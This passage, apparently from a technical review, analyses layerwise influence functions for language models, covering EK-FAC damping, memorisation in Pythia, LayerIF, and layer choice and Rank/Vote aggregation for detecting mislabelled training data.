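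Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at 0.1 times the layer's mean eigenvalue. If all of a layer's gradients were ten times as long, both Λᵢ and λ would be 100 times as large, and the effective number would not change. With a single λ for the whole network, layers with longer gradients would keep more of their weight.

The effective number still depends on how unequal the eigenvalues are. Suppose a layer has 1,000 weights and a mean eigenvalue of 1, so that λ is 0.1. If all the eigenvalues are 1, the effective number is 1,000/1.1, or about 909. If ten eigenvalues are 100 and the rest are 0, it is about 10. The gradient energy is 1,000 in both cases. Damped reweighting can therefore create differences between layers with equal energy. Layers of equal size will contribute equally only if their eigenvalues are similarly distributed.

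This derivation explains only part of the even average. It concerns a text's influence on itself and uses sampled tokens, whereas Grosse and colleagues averaged scores between queries and different training texts. A related result applies to those scores. For a fixed query gradient q at one layer, the mean square of the undamped score over sampled training gradients is

E[(qᵀG_ℓ⁻¹g)²] = qᵀG_ℓ⁻¹q,

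which is the query's own self-influence at that layer. For sampled queries, this also averages n. Unrelated texts therefore tend to get scores of about the same size from every layer with the same number of weights.

### The effect of selecting the top texts

Grosse and colleagues averaged over the texts with the highest total scores, and this selection also affects the layer profile. If every training text got a random score from each of the nine groups of layers, drawn independently from the same distribution, the texts with the highest totals would have high scores in several groups or a very high score in one, and no group would be favoured. Averaged over many top texts, each group would contribute about a ninth of the total, even though the scores had nothing to do with the query.

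Many of the real top texts are clearly relevant to their queries, so these scores are not just noise. But an even average across the layers is weak evidence that what the model has learned is spread evenly.

Selecting the top-scoring texts also favours layers whose scores vary more, so a layer's share of the total among those texts partly reflects how much its scores differ between texts. For example, if two layers give independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1, the first will account for about 90% of the total among the selected texts, because it has 90% of the variance.

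The differences between kinds of query are more informative, because the number of weights is the same for every query, but they may also be confounded. A factual query can have larger self-influence in the upper layers than a mathematical one, and every training text, relevant or not, would then tend to get larger scores there. Comparing the profile of the top texts with that of random texts for the same query would help separate this effect from a real match between texts.

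A text can also drop out of the analysis because its contributions from different layers cancel. If it scores +1 through the lower layers and −1 through the upper ones, its total is zero and it won't be among the top 500. The rankings by thirds have the same limitation because they only reorder 10,000 texts that already had high totals.

### The weights left out

The profile covers only MLP weights, so "evenly spread through the network" means evenly spread over the MLPs. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives an idea of how much this leaves out. It compares EK-FAC with a slower iterative method that does not treat layers as independent, using a small language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text. EK-FAC's agreement score with the slower method was 0.612,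 but only 0.523 when EK-FAC used the MLP weights alone.

Attention weights may also carry a different kind of influence. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces training data to induction heads, the parts of attention layers that help a model continue a repeated pattern. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the most influential texts contained exact repetitions. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they included tables of monthly values, lists of similar search queries, and fragments of web-page code. These examples don't profile all the layers, but they show abstract patterns outside the MLPs. Vitel and Chhabra prefer middle attention layers for estimating influence, as the next section discusses.

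Adding the output layer could change the profile considerably. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its output matrix has roughly 38 million weights, about eight times as many as the two MLP matrices of one block combined. Its average undamped self-influence would also be about eight times as large, by the derivation above. Damping would probably reduce this greatly, because most tokens are rare and the corresponding eigenvalues are small.

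### Memorised text in Pythia models

Later work on memorised text found, by contrast, that the lower layers were the most involved in both memorising and forgetting. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, which studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Their method follows the loss on a text through training. If one part of a training step subtracts the vector u from the weights, it changes the loss by

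−Φ·u = −‖Φ‖ ‖u‖ cos(Φ, u),

where Φ is the gradient of the text's loss, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Because of this averaging, the changes from all parts of the step add up exactly to the actual change in loss, whereas TracIn is only a first-order estimate. The three factors are the text's sensitivity to changes in the weights, the size of the update, and the alignment between them. Since Φ·u is a sum over weights, it also splits by layer.

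Eichin and colleagues call a sequence memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. They compared 32 memorised sequences that occur more than five times in the training data, 32 memorised sequences that occur at most five times, and two control groups of the same size. In the 1-billion-parameter model, sensitivity and update size developed similarly in all four groups, but alignment differed more. The cosine between a sequence's loss gradient and the update from that same sequence was 0.3 to 0.4 for the often-repeated memorised sequences, about 0.25 for the rarer ones and about 0.18 for the controls.

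Memorised sequences had high alignment, particularly in the lower layers. Eichin and colleagues also removed memorisation from the final model by intervening on a small set of parameters, mostly in lower attention and MLP layers, that had been influential early in training. This is stronger evidence than a layer profile alone because it shows that the model's behaviour depends on those weights.

Grosse and colleagues, by contrast, found influence on famous quotes concentrated in the upper layers. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

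- Grosse and colleagues scored other training texts against a query, while Eichin and colleagues measured the effect of a sequence on itself.
- One study covers only MLP weights, and the other also includes attention.
- One reweights gradients by curvature, and the other uses an estimate of Adam's scaling.
- One uses only the final weights, and the other uses checkpoints from the whole of training.

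Timing may matter most. In Pythia-1B, the loss on memorised sequences diverged from the loss on controls within the first 1% of training. If the lower layers learned these sequences early, another copy at the end of training might change those layers little, and a score computed at the final weights would leave out the lower layers' contribution. Applying both methods to the same model and texts would test this explanation.

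Repeating the 52-billion-parameter study on small open models may not give stable results. Kreer and colleagues tried one of Grosse and colleagues' queries on Pythia-2.8B and judged the texts that EK-FAC ranked highest to be poor. They searched only 400 training texts, which may partly explain this. Repeating the calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. If the scores change between runs, the layer profile may change too, so a replication should report several runs.

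### Layerwise influence as a measure of layer quality

Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LayerIF*, use layerwise influence to decide which parts of a model should get more capacity and which can lose weights. For each transformer block, they compute every training example's influence on the loss over a validation set, using only that block's gradients and curvature. They then add up the positive scores and leave out the negative ones:

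S_ℓ = Σ_z max(I_ℓ(z), 0),

where I_ℓ(z) is the influence of example z through block ℓ. Their hypothesis is that single training examples have little effect through a well-trained block, so a low S_ℓ is a sign of quality.

This sum differs from the signed total that Grosse and colleagues report. If two examples score +5 and −5 at one block, the signed total is 0 but S_ℓ is 5. A block whose scores vary widely around zero therefore gets a high S_ℓ even if the examples have no net effect. Grosse and colleagues warn that summing only positive influences in another calculation may likewise overstate contributions that largely cancel.

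The paper also describes positive scores as harmful in one section and helpful in another. It proposes pruning blocks with low total influence more heavily, even though it treats low influence as a sign of good training and aims to preserve well-trained blocks.

Askari and colleagues tested the scores in two applications. In one, they fine-tuned a model with several LoRA modules, called experts, in each block, and used the scores to decide how many experts to put in each block. In the other, they removed half of the model's weights and used the scores to decide how many to remove from each block. The table compares the average accuracy, in per cent, with that of the best alternative.

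| Model and application | LayerIF | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, experts | 82.27 | 80.97 |
| Gemma-7B, experts | 87.81 | 87.47 |
| Mistral-7B, pruning | 58.81 | 58.52 |
| Gemma-7B, pruning | 45.62 | 45.45 |

The gains are small. The first figure is for the best of three versions of LayerIF, but the other two, at 81.76% and 81.85%, also beat the alternatives. LayerIF led on three of the five datasets in that test.

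For pruning, Askari and colleagues highlight a relative gain of 0.90% on Mistral-7B with the SparseGPT method. That figure compares LayerIF's 60.61% with the 60.07% of AlphaPruning, which uses statistics of each layer's weights to decide what share of them to remove. Removing the same share from every layer gave 60.45%, so LayerIF's lead over the best alternative was only 0.16 percentage points.

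LayerIF gave the same model different allocations of experts for different datasets, which agrees with Grosse and colleagues' finding that layer profiles depend on the query. The allocations also depended strongly on the influence method. Askari and colleagues normally used DataInf, a fast method that includes curvature. They also tried TracIn, and the rank correlations between the two methods' allocations were 0.44, 0.12, 0.09, −0.22 and −0.69 on the five datasets.

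They conclude that methods without curvature fail to capture how well each layer is trained. But they compared only the allocations, not the accuracy of models built from TracIn's allocations. Some disagreement is likely even if both methods work as intended, because correcting for curvature removes differences in gradient size between layers and TracIn keeps them.

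## Choosing layers and combining their scores

Comparing the gradients of every layer in a large model takes a lot of memory and computing time, so researchers often score only some of the layers. They must then choose which layers to use and how to combine their scores. Yeh and colleagues tested small models and recommended the embedding layer. Vitel and Chhabra revisited the question with larger models in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

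### A test with wrong labels

Vitel and Chhabra used eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks included judging the sentiment of a film review and deciding whether one sentence implies another. They reduced every task to two classes, took up to 4,500 training examples, and reversed 20% of the labels at random.

They then fine-tuned a classification head and LoRA matrices beside the query and value matrices of each model's attention layers. They scored every training example against 500 validation examples, using the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores, retrained from the original starting point, and measured accuracy on 500 test examples. If the scores are good, this should remove mislabeled examples and raise accuracy. They repeated each test with 10 random seeds.

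One baseline removed 30% of the examples at random, and the other removed every mislabeled example plus enough clean ones to reach 30%.

Three kinds of score were compared: TracIn at the single checkpoint, the cosine of the two gradients, and DataInf. DataInf is an influence function with a cheap approximation of the inverse curvature. Instead of averaging the outer products of the training gradients and inverting the result, it inverts a matrix for each example and averages the inverses:

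((1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Each matrix on the right has a simple inverse, so the score at one layer becomes

(1/λ) [g′·g − (1/N) Σᵢ (g′·gᵢ)(gᵢ·g) / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)],

where g is the gradient of the training example and g′ that of the query. The second term reduces the score if the two gradients match along directions that many training gradients share. The formula contains only inner products of gradients, and each of these still splits into activation products and upstream-gradient products.

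The approximation can be rough. For a single weight with training gradients of 1 and 3 and λ = 1, the exact inverse is 1/6, or about 0.17, while DataInf averages 1/2 and 1/10 to get 0.3. The error is smaller for layers with few weights, so DataInf suits LoRA.

### The best layers differ between models

Vitel and Chhabra scored the embedding layer, the classification head and each quarter of the attention layers separately. They froze the embeddings during training but still computed gradients for them. DataInf required too much computation for the embedding layer. The table shows how often each group gave higher test accuracy than the other groups with the same score, task and seed.

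| Model and score | Embedding | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, TracIn | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| RoBERTa-Large, DataInf | – | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, TracIn | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, DataInf | – | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, TracIn | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
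| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, DataInf | – | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, TracIn | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, DataInf | – | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On Mistral, the lower half of the attention layers worked best, and on Qwen, the middle layers did. The Qwen result was clearest with cosine scores, which had win rates of 0.60 and 0.61 on the second and third quarters of the layers. On RoBERTa, DataInf and cosine scores worked best on later layers, but TracIn scores worked best on the embedding layer.

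The classification head came last or joint last in every row except DataInf on RoBERTa. Vitel and Chhabra report that the best layers on Mistral beat the worst, usually the head, by 10–15%. For TracIn alone, averaging their results over the eight tasks gives a smaller gap of 5 percentage points.

On Llama, no choice of layers clearly beat random removal. On QQP, a task about duplicate questions, random removal gave 80.2% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the best influence score. Many mislabeled examples were among the highest-scored as well as the lowest-scored.

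Vitel and Chhabra suspect that this is because Llama has only 16 attention layers, but one shallow model is too little evidence to confirm it. When they scored single LoRA matrices in two of Llama's layers, a few settings did slightly better than random removal. However, they chose those two layers for catching the most wrong labels, and someone cleaning real data would not know which layers do that.

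The best layers also changed with the task, so the middle layers are only a rough guide. In a further test, Qwen and Mistral learned to transform sentences and solve arithmetic problems, and a score counted as good if it ranked training examples of the query's own type first. Early layers did poorly. The best results usually came from layers 20 to 24, well above the middle of both networks, which have 28 and 32 attention layers.

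### Does cancellation predict which layers work?

Yeh and colleagues attributed the last layer's poor scores to cancellation. If they were right, layers with a low cancellation ratio should give better results. Vitel and Chhabra estimated the ratio at one checkpoint in three of the models and compared it with test accuracy after filtering. The rank correlations within each group of layers were between −0.3 and 0.3, and most were between −0.1 and 0.1.

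Llama is the clearest counterexample. Its classification head had a ratio of 3.1, lower than that of any quarter of the attention layers, but it was the worst layer to use for scoring. The first quarter of the attention layers had the highest ratio, 8.4, and was among the best.

The embedding layer had the lowest ratio in RoBERTa and Llama and by far the lowest in Mistral. This may partly reflect rare tokens, because when a token occurs in only one text, no other text can cancel that text's contribution.

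Vitel and Chhabra also prove a theorem about two weights, θ with little cancellation and ω with a lot, and two training examples, one mislabelled and one clean. Adding ω to the TracIn score widens the gap between the two examples' scores for at least one query.

Suppose the mislabelled example has a gradient of −1 at θ and 5 at ω, and the clean one has 2 at θ and −5 at ω. The two gradients at ω sum to zero. If the query's gradient at θ is 1, the scores from θ alone are −1 and 2, which correctly places the mislabelled example 3 below the clean one. The table shows the effect of including ω.

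| Query's gradient at ω | Mislabelled example | Clean example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 7 |

In the first row, ω helps. In the second, it narrows the gap, which Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge can happen. In the third, the gap is wider but the order is wrong. The theorem still counts this as an improvement because it uses only the size of the gap. The proof also assumes that the two weights have gradients of the same sign for at least one query. The theorem therefore shows that a weight with high cancellation can help in some case, but not that it usually does.

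### How far the two studies conflict

Yeh and colleagues used a case-deletion test, with a separate list of training examples for each query. Vitel and Chhabra make one list for all 500 validation examples and measure accuracy on other examples. A shared rare word can help find the training comment behind one prediction, but it matters much less in an average over all 500. So a layer could be good for one task and mediocre for the other.

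The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. With averaged TracIn scores, the embedding layer (the first) beat the classification head (the last) in all four of Vitel and Chhabra's models. Their best results on the larger models came from the layers in between, which the earlier BERT experiments had not included. The papers do disagree about whether cancellation explains the results and whether to recommend the embedding layer for large models.

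### What averaging does to the scores

By default, an example's score is the average of its scores across all layers and validation examples. Opposite scores at different layers therefore cancel. If one layer's scores are ten times as large as another's, the average depends mostly on the layer with the larger scores.

Vitel and Chhabra propose two alternatives. For each combination of layer and validation example, Rank ranks the training examples from 0 (lowest score) upward, then adds up each training example's ranks across all combinations. Vote instead gives k votes to the lowest-scored training example in each combination, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. The researchers then remove the training examples with the lowest rank totals or the most votes.

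Here is an invented case with three training examples, two layers and one validation example, using k = 2:

| Training example | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Average | Rank total | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −3 | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | −40 | 4 | −18 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 20 | −1 | 9.5 | 3 | 1 |

Averaging removes B because of its large negative score at layer 1, even though it has the highest score at layer 2. Rank and Vote remove A, which scores low at both layers.

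Rank totals and votes only sort the examples. They don't estimate effects on the loss, so they lose information if B's large score reflects a large effect. We would need a test to show whether they sort the examples better.

### Why voting rescued the classification head

The next table shows the reported Mistral accuracies for TracIn, in per cent, averaged over the eight tasks. Accuracy averaged 73.6% with random removal and 81.9% with every wrong label removed.

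| Layers scored | Average | Rank | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 74.2 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| 1st quarter | 75.2 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| 2nd quarter | 73.3 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
| 3rd quarter | 70.8 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| 4th quarter | 70.2 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 70.6 | 77.7 |
| All layers | 70.2 | 73.3 | 78.3 |

With averaging, scoring all layers gave the same accuracy as scoring the head alone, and both were worse than random removal. The scores from the upper layers and the head probably outweighed the rest. Combining layers by rank, which ignores the size of the scores, raised accuracy by about 3 points when all layers were used. This problem affected DataInf less, with an average of 73.6% for all layers and 69.8% for the head. The version Vitel and Chhabra used divides each layer's scores by a quantity proportional to that layer's mean squared gradient, which keeps layers with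 large gradients from dominating.

Voting raised the results in every row and almost removed the differences between layers. On Mistral, the head rose from rank 12 to joint first in the paper's overall ranking of methods. Part of its poor performance therefore came from the averaging rather than from a lack of information in its gradients.

The head's improvement must come from the way voting combines validation examples, because the head was scored alone, with no other layers to combine. Rank and Vote both also skip validation examples that the model got wrong, but this can't be the main reason for the improvement, since Rank hardly improved the head.

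The two factors of the score suggest an explanation. In a two-class output layer, the product of two prediction errors is positive if the labels match and negative if they differ. If the hidden states are similar enough that the activation factor is always positive, each training example helps every query with its own label and hurts every query with the other label. Mislabelled examples tend to have large errors, so they get large positive and large negative scores. The table shows invented scores for one query of each class, with k = 1 for the votes.

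| Training example | Positive query | Negative query | Average | Rank total | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled negative | −9 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrongly labelled positive | 10 | −9 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Correctly labelled positive | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Averaging would remove the clean example, and Rank can't separate the three. Vote finds both mislabeled examples because it counts an example's harm to one class without subtracting its benefit to the other.

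Vitel and Chhabra did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that wrong labels gather at both ends of the TracIn ranking. It also fits the finding that voting made the cosine results worse on Mistral. With cosine scores from the second quarter, voting lowered accuracy on the sentiment task from 88.9% to 76.4%. Cosines remove the size of the errors, so mislabelled examples no longer stand out.

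If the explanation is right, voting works partly by finding examples with large errors. The simplest way to target such examples is to remove those with the highest training loss. Comparing voting with this baseline would show how much the influence calculation contributes.

Voting helped less on Llama, where it raised the win rate of TracIn's head scores only from 0.17 to 0.28. There it improved accuracy on sentiment and inference tasks but lowered accuracy on QQP and on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement.

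The number of votes, k, also matters. The paper defines k as the number of examples to remove, which would be up to 1,350, but reports using 30 in the main experiments. In a separate test on Qwen, values between 10 and 50 worked best for TracIn and DataInf. The best value for data with more or fewer wrong labels is unknown.

Layers close together gave similar scores, while scores from early, middle and late layers often differed. This suggests that layers at different depths are useful for finding different wrong labels, and that combining their scores should help. But on Mistral, voting with all the layers did no better than voting with the first quarter of them.

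### The noise detection rate

Retraining for every choice of layer takes a lot of computing time. Vitel and Chhabra therefore propose a quicker measure, the noise detection rate, which is the share of wrong labels that fall among the lowest-scored examples. If 900 of 4,500 labels are wrong and 630 of those are in the lowest-scored 30%, the rate is 70%, compared with about 30% for a random ranking.

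The rate's rank correlation with accuracy after retraining was 0.4 to 0.7 for averaged scores and 0.6 to 0.9 for TracIn and DataInf with voting. Computing the rate requires knowing which labels are wrong, so researchers can use it to compare methods in an experiment but can't measure it directly on uncleaned data.

LoRA uses two small matrices. The first shortens the activation, and the second, called B, expands it to the size of the layer's output. In every model, the B matrix beside the attention layer's value matrix caught the most wrong labels, and Vitel and Chhabra recommend it for scoring.

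The outer-product rule suggests why B may do better than A. B's gradient combines the full upstream gradient with an activation whose dimension A has already reduced. A's gradient uses the full activation, but its upstream gradient passes back through B, which LoRA normally sets to zero at the start of training. This doesn't explain why the value matrix works better than the query matrix.

### Do influence functions fail on language models?

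Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of layers. Besides the tests with harmful data and hidden triggers, they checked whether the training example each method ranked first belonged to the same class as the query. The classes were five emotions, ten sentence transformations and ten kinds of arithmetic problem. The table shows the success rates for Llama 2, with the best of three gradient-based scores in the last column.

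| Dataset | Hidden-state similarity | Best gradient-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 88.5% | 33.2% |
| Sentence transformations | 100% | 39.0% |
| Arithmetic problems | 100% | 99.0% |

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples that each method selected. This gives stronger evidence of influence than matching classes does, because it measures an effect of training. The examples chosen by hidden-state similarity gave better models for emotions and sentence transformations, but all the methods did about equally well for arithmetic.

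One of the three reasons they give for the failures is that the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ when the curvature matrix H has low rank, so curvature makes almost no difference. The proof expands the inverse as a series in H/λ, which converges only if every eigenvalue of H is smaller than λ. Low rank does not guarantee this. If H has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10 and λ is 0.1, the inverse along that direction is about 0.1, while I/λ gives 10.

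A low-rank H is zero along most directions. When H is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a language model, these directions don't matter because the training gradients have no component along them. Curvature can therefore change the ranking even when H has very low rank.

Another reason they give is that fine-tuned models may not have converged. In their experiments, the accuracy of gradient-based scores fluctuated during training, while hidden-state similarity remained reliable. Gradient-based scores from a single checkpoint may therefore be inaccurate.

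The reason they consider most fundamental is that changes in the weights don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 moved its weights a distance of 0.13 whether the examples were benign or harmful, but its rate of harmful responses changed by 0.24 percentage points with the benign examples and 90.71 points with the harmful ones. This comparison does not refute the definition, because an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, and two steps of equal length can have very different effects on a query.

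Vitel and Chhabra reply that Li and colleagues used the default average over all layers, and that choosing better layers and combining their scores in better ways can improve on it. Their results support this for wrong labels, and their tests show that the choice of layer also matters for sentence transformations and arithmetic. But they did not repeat the tests with harmful data or hidden triggers.

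Two differences limit how much the reply can explain. Li and colleagues scored only LoRA matrices in the attention layers, so a classification head can't have dominated their scores. They also traced one response at a time, which left only the layers to combine, whereas voting improved the head's results on Mistral by changing how validation examples were combined.

### Layers in large-scale methods

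The choice of layers often depends on compute limits. RISE avoids a backward pass by working at the output layer. LoGra and TrackStar compress the gradients, which makes it practical to score more layers.

Methods for selecting fine-tuning data often score LoRA matrices, usually those beside the attention layers' query and value matrices. The LoRA matrices have few weights to compare, which makes curvature easier to approximate. The stronger reason for scoring them is that if fine-tuning changes only them, a training step can affect the model's output on a query only through them, so leaving out the frozen weights loses nothing.

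This argument doesn't extend to pretraining, which changes all the weights. A score from a few layers leaves out part of the effect of pretraining data, and the only way to find out how much this matters is to compare the score with one from the whole model or with the results of retraining.
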